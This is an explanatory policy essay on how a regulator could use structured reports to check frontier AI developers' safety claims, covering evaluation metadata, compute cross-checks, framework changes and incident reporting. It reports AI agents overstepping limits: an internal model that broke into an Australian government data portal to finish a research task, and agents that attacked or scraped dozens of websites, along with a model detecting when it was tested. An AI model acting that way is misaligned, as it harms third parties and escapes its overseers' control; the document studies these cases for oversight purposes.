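| Typical (median) completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
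| Model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter | 1.8% of 49,865 |
| Groups of scores from several organizations that differed by more than the 5% threshold | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |

For tests of AI agents, the list also included the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and every single result lacked both.

The comparison between developers and third parties is the most relevant to a regulator because it covers the same models and benchmarks. Independent testers also did badly, but developers gave none of the basic settings. Some settings may be missing because a volunteer copied a score into the database from a chart in a company's announcement, but didn't copy the settings from an appendix. For a regulator, though, a setting that hard to find is almost as bad as a missing one.

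Most of these results measure general ability, not danger, so the figures can't be applied directly to safety tests. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of agent benchmark results but 0.8% of safety benchmark results. Outside checks would be especially useful for agents now, after the Hugging Face hack.

### Why different scores can both be right

The 51.9% figure covers only 181 groups. About 900 model-benchmark pairs were reported by more than one organization, and scores diverged in only 7.2% of them. The two percentages have different denominators, and many of the 900 pairs probably lack comparable scores from two organizations.

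The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. Suppose two testers each draw 100 questions from a large pool, and the model can answer half of the pool. The scores they measure will differ by more than five percentage points about 44% of the time, even if neither tester makes a mistake. With 1,000 questions each, that falls to about 2%. A sensible rule would compare the difference with the uncertainty of both scores, which requires knowing the number of questions.

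Differences in method can change a score much more than chance does. Researchers have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B model on the same knowledge test because they used different testing software. Batzner and colleagues keep both scores in their database as valid records. They also calculated perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, for Llama-2-7B. From the same underlying results, they got 5.47 when they averaged over tokens and 8.79 when they averaged over words.

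They also reran some published tests and compared the answers one by one, which revealed two problems that the total scores would not have shown. On one benchmark, the published run and theirs had used different questions despite following the same recipe. On another, one model's published answers were empty and had scored zero, while their own copy of the model produced real answers.

These cases suggest how a regulator should handle a discrepancy between two records. Software compares their settings, and if the answer format or the number of attempts differs, that may explain the gap. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *All guides*, a direct comparison is invalid if the test sections, scoring variants or units differ. If all the fields match and the gap is too big to be chance, an official has a good reason to ask the developer about it. If the fields are empty, nobody can tell whether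 the settings differed.

### Filing through the SEC

One way to require tagged reports is to use the existing disclosure system for listed companies. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes two additions to SEC forms. The first is an item for AI incidents on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events within four business days. The second is a permanent section of the annual report, Form 10-K, on how a company uses AI, who oversees it, what the main risks are and which outside suppliers it depends on. The main elements would have XBRL tags so that analysts can compare companies.

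They modelled this on the SEC's 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents, which they think has made disclosures faster and easier to compare. To show the need, they collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Most were about deals and financial results, about two-thirds were positive in tone, and safety rarely came up.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) make the argument more broadly in *AI Governance through Markets*. They expect standardized disclosures to help insurers, auditors, customers and investors price AI risk, which would reward careful developers even without a regulator.

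The SEC route would use a filing system, tagging software and penalties for false statements that already exist, but it fits catastrophic risk poorly. Under the proposal, a company would have to report events that meaningfully affect its business, such as an outage or a model that misprices loans. A model that learns to help with a biological weapon, or escapes from a test without costing its developer anything, might never meet that standard. Strauss and colleagues chose this standard because they prefer measurable effects to what they call abstract capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when Strauss and colleagues made the proposal, so it includes changing the law to make large private companies report.

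*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from safety instead, and its list of things to report includes dangerous capabilities and near misses as well as actual harm. Tagged SEC filings could be a useful second source about the same companies, but a safety office would still need its own form.

### Why not let a language model read the reports?

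The strongest objection to tagging is that software no longer needs it. US law defines machine-readable data as data that a computer can easily process without human intervention and without losing meaning. When Congress wrote tagging into law, a PDF clearly failed that test. A language model can now read a hundred-page system card in a minute and put the scores in a table, so a PDF may now pass.

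In 2025, the accounting researcher Marcelo Farr and three colleagues asked a language model for 26 standard figures from each of 5,000 company annual reports (XBRL International, *With AI, structured data wins the day*, 2025). The model got 18.24% of the figures wrong from plain text, 15.75% from web pages and 9.19% from XBRL (Lugo, *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, 2026). For 200 figures, that would be about 36 errors from plain text and 18 from XBRL.

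Invented figures were rare, at under 2%. More often the model took a real number from the wrong line or misread thousands as millions. XBRL almost eliminated the errors of scale because it stores every amount in full. A number taken from the wrong line is harder to notice than an invented one because it does appear in the report.

Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap has probably narrowed. It may not have closed entirely, because a newer version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes in some areas when the researchers repeated the test. Even so, a regulator shouldn't build an expensive tagging system just to prevent language models from misreading tables.

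The better reason for a form is that no reader can recover a number the report leaves out. In the Evaluation Cards audit, 93.9% of results lacked the temperature, and even a perfect language model could only mark it as "not stated".

With tags, the developer decides what an ambiguous description means, which is better than leaving that decision to the regulator. The law could instead list the required facts, let developers state them in prose, and leave the regulator's software to extract them. That would capture much of the benefit. But if the software interpreted "tested with safeguards" as "filters on" and the developer meant something else, the developer could say that it never made the claim. The regulator could hold the developer to that answer if the developer had selected "filters on" itself.

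Choosing the right category was also much harder for language models than finding the number. XBRL International's *Beyond the hype* describes tests of 2025 models in which the best scored up to 72% at finding financial facts but no more than 17% at matching them to the correct tag out of more than 10,000. Today's models would presumably do much better, and an AI form would have far fewer choices. A sensible arrangement is for a language model to draft the form from the system card and an employee who knows how the tests were run to correct and approve it. A form won't replace the prose, which the regulator can analyze with its own model.

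### Keeping the form up to date

A fixed form can become obsolete within a year. Every Eval Ever, for example, works best for text-based tests of a single model and only partly supports tests of several agents working together. A test of the latter kind led to the Hugging Face hack a few months after Every Eval Ever launched.

Its designers handle this by numbering each version of the schema. A new version can add fields without changing old records, so a 2026 result stays valid under the 2026 rules. The designers add a field only if somebody already reports the information, most contributors consider it necessary to interpret or reuse the score, and others could be expected to report it in future. Anything else can go in a general field for additional details.

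A regulator could use that general field to spot new kinds of tests early. If three developers describe the same new kind of test there, it is probably time to add a dedicated field for it.

But if the definition of "attempt" changes every year, nobody can follow a developer's results over time. It would make sense to keep a few core fields stable, including the model version, number of questions, attempts, score and tester, and to revise the rest annually. Legislators should leave the list of fields to the agency, because a field written into a statute may take years to change.

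### Secret and hazardous fields

Some answers would be dangerous to publish. A list of the questions about growing a virus that a model answered correctly could help somebody grow it, and a description of a filter's weak points would help people get around it. Other answers, such as the details of a training run, are only commercially sensitive.

Secrecy also protects the tests themselves. SecureBio, which builds biology evaluations, gives out only summary statistics so that developers can't identify particular tasks and train their models to do better on them. For such a test, the developer doesn't have question-by-question results to file, so the tester would have to send them to the regulator directly.

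Complete secrecy is rarely necessary. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark with hazardous details removed, such as a virus's name. Government bodies, including the EU AI Office's safety unit and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, have set out what evaluators should report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, advises evaluators to report the test's purpose, method, exact configuration and uncertainty, and to be selective about the rest.

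Kolt and colleagues would sort information by who receives it. Only governments would get details of training and development. Risk assessments, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, provided those developers share their own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap, because a technique for making a model safer can also reveal how the company built it.

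The developer could file one record in a database, and the regulator could publish part of it. The public version should mark each hidden field and give the reason from a fixed list, such as "hazardous", "trade secret" or "protects the test". It should also distinguish "not measured" from "not applicable". Readers could then tell a withheld number from a test the developer never ran, which they can't do with a blank space or a blacked-out paragraph.

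The confidential half creates a security risk, because a state office that collected every developer's known weaknesses in one place would be an attractive target for hackers and might be less secure than the companies it oversees. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the most hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from it. For these details, the regulator's database would then hold only the body's name, the date and what it had confirmed.

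## Which contradictions could a regulator find by comparing reports?

Once developers file safety data in structured fields, a regulator can check the entries against each other. The easiest checks need only one report, but those most likely to expose a deliberate misstatement need evidence from outside the company.

| Comparison | What the regulator needs | What it is most likely to reveal |
|---|---|---|
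| Numbers within one report | One filing | Typing errors, missing details about the method |
| Computing power, calculated in two ways | Figures on the chips and the training data | Wrong units, a model wrongly placed below a legal threshold |
| One version of a document with the next | Old filings | Tests and promises that the developer dropped |
| A risk judgment with the developer's own rule | The safety framework and the model report | Teams that read a rule differently, broken commitments |
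| The developer's account with someone else's | Reports from testers or victims | Omissions, false statements |

### The impossible 83%

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 83% on a single run of a test with 50 pass-or-fail questions. That score is impossible, because 41 correct answers make 82% and 42 make 84%.

*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) describes a way to find impossible averages in psychology papers. Psychologists often ask people to rate something on a whole-number scale, such as 1 to 7. If 20 people answer, the average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 must be wrong. Brown and Heathers found 71 papers with suitable data, and about half contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 papers and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

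A regulator can check whether a reported percentage is possible given the number of questions, which works best on short tests. With 50 questions, only 51 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 are possible, so the check would catch about half of random typing errors. With 100 questions or more, every whole percentage is possible and the check catches nothing. Reporting one decimal place helps a lot, because with 200 questions only 201 of the 1,001 values from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible. Asking for the number of correct answers is simpler still.

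An impossible score usually has an innocent explanation. If the developer ran the 50 questions four times and averaged the results, 166 correct answers out of 200 would make exactly 83%. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved 74.9% of 477 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Solving 357 tasks would give 74.8% and solving 358 would give 75.1%, so the score is probably an average over several attempts. A regulator can often use this check to discover that a report has left out the number of attempts.

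Software can also check whether a model's scores for different numbers of tries are consistent. Suppose a model gets ten tries at each of 100 tasks, and 5% of its tries succeed. That makes 50 successes, so it can't have solved more than 50 of the tasks. If the report lists 60 solved tasks, the two figures come from different runs or one of them is wrong.

Software can also recalculate the margin of error. A score of 41% with a margin of 2 percentage points needs about 2,300 questions with one try each, so software could flag that margin if the test had only 200 questions.

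Psychologists have automated this kind of recalculation with a program called statcheck. Psychology papers usually report a p-value, which measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, beside the two numbers needed to calculate it. Statcheck redoes the calculation. *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) used it to check more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers with p-values had at least one that didn't match the numbers reported beside it. In one paper in eight, the error may have changed whether a result counted as statistically significant.

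These more serious errors occurred more often among results that the researchers had reported as significant, which is usually what researchers hope for. An AI regulator could check whether a developer's errors also tend to favor the result it wants. Random slips should make a model look more dangerous about as often as they make it look safer, so a developer whose errors nearly all make its model look safer deserves closer scrutiny.

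Statcheck can find results in ordinary text because psychology journals require authors to write the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value in a fixed order. It skips results that don't follow this format. AI developers have no such convention for scores, attempts and margins.

The simplest check is to compare two mentions of the same fact. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI showed a chart that put the model's rate of deception in coding tasks at 50%, while its written announcement gave 16.5%. Viewers noticed within hours, partly because the bar for 50% was shorter than the one for 47.4% beside it. Even specialists in documentation make such mistakes. The abstract of the Evaluation Cards paper by Reuel and colleagues mentions 101,843 results and 10 interviews, but the introduction mentions 101,955 and 12, probably because somebody updated one passage and forgot the other.

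### Two ways to calculate computing power

Few figures in a model report have a fixed relation to each other, but the ones about training do. A common approximation, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only these "active" parameters count. For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

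6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The other method starts from the hardware. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips for 60 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and kept them at 40% of full speed on average. A day has 86,400 seconds:

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 60 × 86,400 = 3.3 × 10^25 operations

The results differ by 8%, which is close enough given how rough both methods are. Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B agree almost exactly under the first test. Meta reported 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 operations from those parameter and token counts.

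A large gap matters most near a legal threshold. California's legal threshold is 10^26 operations, so this model appears to be well below it. But if the developer's records show that the same chips ran for 181 days, the hardware method gives 10^26 operations, and the company may have legal duties it hasn't acknowledged.

The developer might have a good explanation, because the first formula leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer trains it on the results. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the model generated 40 trillion tokens during this stage, that alone would add 3.2 × 10^25 operations and nearly double the total. The formula also leaves out the computing used to produce synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model. These stages can use a large share of the computing, so the first formula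 on its own becomes less useful as developers rely on them more.

The hardware method counts all work done on those chips in those days. It might overcount if some of the time went to failed runs, or undercount if the developer generated its synthetic data somewhere else. Halving the number of digits the chips use for each number can also double their speed. Developers should therefore state on the form which stages and which level of precision each estimate covers.

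Developers often calculate the 40% figure, called utilisation, by dividing the result of the first formula by the chips' maximum output. The second method then reproduces the first, so the check can never fail. A regulator can avoid this by leaving utilisation off the form and calculating it instead. Here it would be 43%, which is normal for a large training run, while 10% or 95% would need an explanation.

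The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models let a company estimate its computing power by either method. Requiring both would let the Commission check one estimate against the other with little extra work. The EU's documentation form also asks for energy use, which the Commission could use to make a third estimate. If each chip and its share of cooling and other equipment draws 1.4 kilowatts, 16,000 of them use about 32 million kilowatt-hours in 60 days. A developer could make up consistent figures for chips, days and tokens, but the power company has its own record of the electricity used.

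### What the new version leaves out

In April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, along with a list of changes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned versions of its models, which the list did not mention. Adler probably knew the old text better than most readers. Someone who sees only the new version has no reason to look for the missing requirement.

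If each commitment had an identifier, software could list every commitment in the old version of a framework that is missing from the new one. Some will have moved to another document, or the developer may have merged two into one. The developer should therefore mark each missing commitment as "replaced by" another or "withdrawn", with a reason. California already requires a justification for material changes to a framework, so this would mostly make missing justifications easier to spot.

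Accountants have a method for this too. The amount a company owes at the start of a year, plus new borrowing, minus repayments, must equal what it owes at the end. A regulator could require the same of safeguards:

safeguards in the last report + added − withdrawn = safeguards in this report

If a developer's spring report lists 12 safeguards, and the developer then adds three and reports withdrawing one, its autumn report should list 14. If it lists only 13, one is missing without explanation. A regulator could do the same count for danger thresholds, promised tests and incidents still under investigation.

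Counting commitments won't reveal that a developer has weakened one, for example by changing "will test" to "may test". Software can highlight the changed words, but a person has to decide whether the change matters.

### A rule and its result

A model report should agree with the developer's own safety framework. Under its framework, Larkfield AI, the invented company, would rule out danger only if its model scored below 30% on a virology test, and the model scored 41%. If the company had then selected "threshold not reached" in its report, software could have flagged the entry immediately.

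Real rules are often harder to apply. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and rated its cybersecurity capability as "High". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model at that level, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. The group said OpenAI had therefore broken California's law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the rule only for models that can also act on their own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

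This looks more like an inconsistency than a lie. The team that wrote the framework and the team that released the model may well have read the same sentence differently. A form could have exposed the problem months earlier by making OpenAI fill in separate fields for the cybersecurity level, the level of autonomy, and the safeguard that each combination requires. OpenAI would then have had to choose a reading before it had a model to release.

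The Midas Project used public documents to find the problem. An official with confidential filings could also check, for example, whether the model report and the quarterly summary of risks from internal use give the same judgment about the same model.

### When an outside tester gets a different score

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark, tested the released model and got about 10%. One version of the test had 180 problems and the other had 290, so a 15-point gap is about four times what chance would typically produce.

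Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power per problem, better supporting software or the other set of problems. The model OpenAI released also differed slightly from the one it had tested in December. Each of these explanations corresponds to a field, so a regulator with complete records for both tests could have seen which applied.

Regulators can seldom compare two organizations' scores for the same model on the same benchmark, because only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues studied have scores from more than one organization. A regulator could get more scores to compare by choosing a few of a developer's tests at random and paying someone else to repeat them.

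The tester should send the results straight to the regulator. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Even when outsiders get confidential information, the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of their work and what they publish. If the tester filed separately, the regulator could find a result missing from the model report because the tester's record of it would have no match.

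Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since a small change to a model can make an accurate finding misleading within days. A database would record the model version each outside finding covers and the conditions under which it is valid. Software could then flag a developer that cites a June finding to support a model it changed in September.

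### Eighty-three days

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model that lacked the usual safeguards to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model couldn't find the figures, so it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal run by the federal agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

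| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness in its system | 88 |
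| About September 19 | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Then the news took nine days to get through the Australian government.

The definition of a reportable incident was a bigger obstacle than the deadline. Counting from August 12, New York's 72-hour limit would have run out on August 15, the five days in the EU's Code of Practice on August 17, and California's 15 days on August 27. Any of these deadlines would have shortened the 29-day delay, but New York's law isn't yet in force, and a report to the EU wouldn't necessarily have reached the Australian government. California had already decided that the Hugging Face hack didn't meet its definition of a critical safety incident, and the Medicare breach did less obvious harm, so it probably wouldn't have met the definition either.

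Deadlines of this kind would not have shortened the first 54 days, because they all start when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to suspect it. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face hack in July prompted it to review its earlier test runs. To speed up discovery, a law would have to require developers to monitor their tests, as OpenAI proposed to California in August. California's form does not include the discovery date. If it did, a regulator could at least measure the delay.

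Two more fields, for the affected organization and the date the developer told it, would have exposed the silence after August 12. Software could then list every incident where the notification date had been blank for more than a few days. California's four required items include neither field. The form should also specify a time zone. The agent got into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in Canberra, when it was still June 18 in San Francisco, so two accurate reports could have given different dates.

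OpenAI's account of the damage also changed. Its September 10 email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. But its September 28 statement, which Gibson (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI was still investigating, so both statements may have been accurate when it made them. "We found no evidence" can mean that the company checked everything or that it has only started to look. A form could distinguish these cases by offering the answers "yes", "ruled out" and "not yet known", and could keep the earlier answer on file when the developer changes it.

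Developers often add to their incident reports after filing them. In July, OpenAI added four more services to its account of the Hugging Face hack, according to Abdullahi's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). A regulator should expect such updates and shouldn't punish them, or developers will wait to file until they know everything. An update is more worrying if it comes only after an outsider has found the same thing.

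On September 24, Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, had found attacks that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, including some on Australian government sites. Four days later, OpenAI released a statement describing its models' activity at four Australian public bodies. If OpenAI had already filed incident reports with a regulator, an official could have checked within minutes which of Transluce's cases were missing from them.

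Another investigator, the security company Asymmetric Security, counted 55 websites that OpenAI's agents had targeted between March and September 20, according to Smalley's *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (2026). Most of the data the agents collected was public, so the count doesn't mean OpenAI should have reported 55 break-ins. Even the four Australian cases on OpenAI's own list ranged from running commands on a server to downloading apparently public statistics. A regulator can compare two lists of incidents only if both define an incident the same way.

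Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government plans a regulator that could fine companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory, time-bound reports that would cover "misaligned behaviour", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That wording would include the Medicare breach, even though the prime minister called its direct effects minor, because it depends on what the model did and not on how much harm followed. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Software also can't check whether a company notified the regulator "rapidly" without a numerical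 deadline.

### Facts that nobody reports twice

Most figures in an AI report are not tied together the way double-entry bookkeeping ties together a company's accounts. If Larkfield files a virology score of 14% instead of 41%, and changes the number of correct answers to match, no other figure in its report has to change. Its hacking score wouldn't reveal the error, because a model can be good at virology and bad at hacking. Training compute is the main exception, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is.

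The law can make up for some of this by having two parties report the same fact.

| Fact | One report | A second report |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a dangerous-capability test | The developer's model report | The outside tester's own filing |
| Training compute | The developer's figures for parameters and data | The data centre operator's figures for chips and electricity |
| A break-in by an AI agent | The developer's incident report | The victim's report to its own authorities |
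| Risk from internal use | The developer's quarterly summary | The auditor's yearly report |
| Number of tests run | A list the developer files before testing | The developer's model report |

In the last row, as in the sum for safeguards, the number of tests planned must equal the total reported, cancelled and withheld. A developer that plans ten tests and reports six has to account for the other four.

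A second report adds little if it comes from the same source as the first. If one employee copies a score into two forms, the forms will match even when the score is wrong. Comparing them may reveal a typing error, but it can't reveal a bad test or a false claim. Reports from an electricity supplier or the victim of a hack are more useful, because neither has much reason to protect the developer. A report from a tester who hopes for more work from the developer is less useful than these, but more useful than a second report from the same source.

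Victims are also a limited source because they may not know what happened. Services Australia had nothing to report until it read OpenAI's email. A shared incident number would help. The developer would include it in its filing and in its message to the victim, and the victim would quote it in its own report. Software could then list the developer filings that no victim's report matched. If OpenAI had been required to file in August, the Medicare breach would have been on that list, and an official could have phoned Services Australia.

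## Can outliers be detected among so few developers?

The SEC's screening model compares each company with thousands of others that follow the same accounting rules. Lewis said the aim was to find companies whose accounts "stick out from the pack". A frontier AI regulator would have perhaps ten companies to compare, and each designs many of its own tests.

It is hard to say exactly how many developers California's law covers, but Brookings describes them as "only a handful of actors". A legal summary on JD Supra notes that few companies have disclosed training a model above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. It cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of companies will probably grow more slowly, since one developer can train several models.

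The law's threshold of 10^26 operations adds to the uncertainty. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). This suggests that a developer could reach the frontier without ever crossing the threshold, though Anthropic may still be covered, because a single larger model is enough to bring a company under the law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review, and may recommend changes.

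New York should soon have an official count of large developers, because from January 2027 they must have a disclosure statement on file there. Until then, about a dozen is a reasonable guess. The examples below use ten.

### A rule that could never flag anyone

A common rule of thumb flags any value more than three standard deviations from the average, where the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around that average. If there are only ten developers, this rule can't flag any of them.

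Take the most lopsided case, in which nine developers report 0 and the tenth reports 100. The average is 10, so the tenth is 90 above it and each of the others is 10 below:

standard deviation = √((90² + 9 × 10²) / 9) = √1,000 = 31.6

distance from the average = 90 / 31.6 = 2.85 standard deviations

If the tenth developer had reported a million, the answer would still be 2.85, because the extreme value increases the standard deviation in proportion.

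For n developers, the limit is (n − 1) / √n. Suppose one value is d above the average. The others must then be d below it in total. The standard deviation is smallest when each of them is d / (n − 1) below the average, which makes it d√n / (n − 1). Dividing d by this gives the limit.

With 11 developers, no value can be more than 3.02 standard deviations from the mean, so a three-standard-deviation rule could flag one developer only if the other ten had almost identical values. With 5,500 companies the limit is 74, which is too high to matter in practice.

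### Twenty false alarms

The regulator could lower the cut-off to about 2.2 standard deviations. If honest scores follow a bell curve, each of ten honest developers would then have a 1% chance of being flagged on any one field.

But a structured report has many fields. If ten developers each fill in 200 numbers, the regulator tests 2,000 values, and a test with a 1% false positive rate would produce about 20 false flags even if every report is accurate. A developer with an unusual scoring method could get most of these flags, because the method affects many of its fields at once.

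A stricter cut-off reduces the false flags but misses more errors. To keep the chance of even one false flag at about 5%, the regulator would have to limit the chance for each value to 0.05 / 2,000, or 0.0025%. To be flagged, a value would then have to be about nine standard deviations from the average, with both figures calculated from the other nine developers. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, files its virology score as 14% instead of 41%, and the others average 41%. The test would catch the error only if the others' standard deviation was 3 points or less.

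Twenty false flags are tolerable if each one leads only to a short email, and a test that produces them is probably better than one that misses almost everything. But flags would be a poor basis for investigations, because most will be false if misreporting is as rare among AI developers as it seems to be among listed companies.

### Using the median

A large error in a small group is easier to find using the median, or middle value, than the average, because one extreme value hardly changes the median. Suppose ten developers report what share of test attacks their filters blocked. Nine report 88%, 90%, 91%, 92%, 93%, 93%, 94%, 95% and 96%. The tenth means to report 94% but misplaces the decimal point and files 9.4%.

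| Method | Middle of the group | Spread | Distance of the 9.4% from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average and standard deviation | 84.1% | 26.4 points | 2.8 spreads |
| Median and median distance | 92.5% | 3.0 points | 28 spreads |

For the second row, software finds how far each value is from the median and takes the median of those distances, which is 2 points. Multiplying by 1.48 makes the result comparable with a standard deviation. The error stands out, while the lowest correct value, 88%, is only 1.5 spreads from the median.

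This works because the nine honest developers nearly agree. It also works if two or three developers make the same mistake, since the median stays among the correct values as long as those are the majority. But on many AI tests, honest developers don't agree at all.

### When 4% and 59% are both right

Suppose a testing firm measures how often four companies' models guess at facts instead of responding "I don't know". It takes the questions each model failed to answer correctly and calculates the percentage that got a wrong answer. The four models score 59%, 50%, 11% and 4%.

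One firm produced these numbers by running the same test on all four models. If each company had filed its own number, an official might well have suspected that the company with 4% had misplaced a decimal point or used a different definition. But a large difference can be real, because developers can train a model to answer more or less cautiously.

Comparing each model with the median wouldn't flag any of the four either. The median is 30.5%, and every model is roughly 20 to 30 points away from it, so a false figure of 30% would look like the most ordinary result.

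Older tests have the opposite problem, with scores bunched near the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Understanding AI gives scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A regulator could question a reported 97% without comparing it with any other developer's score.

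### A shared yardstick

Comparison would be easier if every developer reported the same measurement. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

A model predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next word fragment. If it always gives the correct fragment a probability of 50%, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which in this example is 0.69. A lower loss means better predictions. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text, and before reinforcement learning.

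OpenAI put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It said that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that it expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

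Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool, published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

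| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index combines many tests into one score. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Ivanov found a similar effect in open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

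Kaplan's second objection is that developers can make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers never see it. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic offered some early evidence that strong pretraining is safer. In an automated audit of four models that went through the later training stages together, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. However, the largest was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which may partly explain its lower score.

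A regulator looking for false reports also can't compare the published figures across companies. OpenAI's latest released model has a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's has 0.237, but each company used its own data and units. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

A regulator could put every model's loss in the same units by testing on the same secret text and averaging over characters instead of word fragments, but its choice of text could still favor some developers. OpenAI's test set, for example, comes from its own code, which its own models may predict better than a competitor's would. Patel and Han (2026) had this problem when they compared models trained on different data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, so they used ten simple benchmarks instead of loss, although the results were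 noisier.

Even a perfect shared measure would add only one more column of ten numbers. It would be more useful for tracking one developer over time.

### Comparing a developer with its own past

Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did this in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, using OpenAI's measurements of 13 models on the same test set. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, a sevenfold increase that any reasonable screen would flag.

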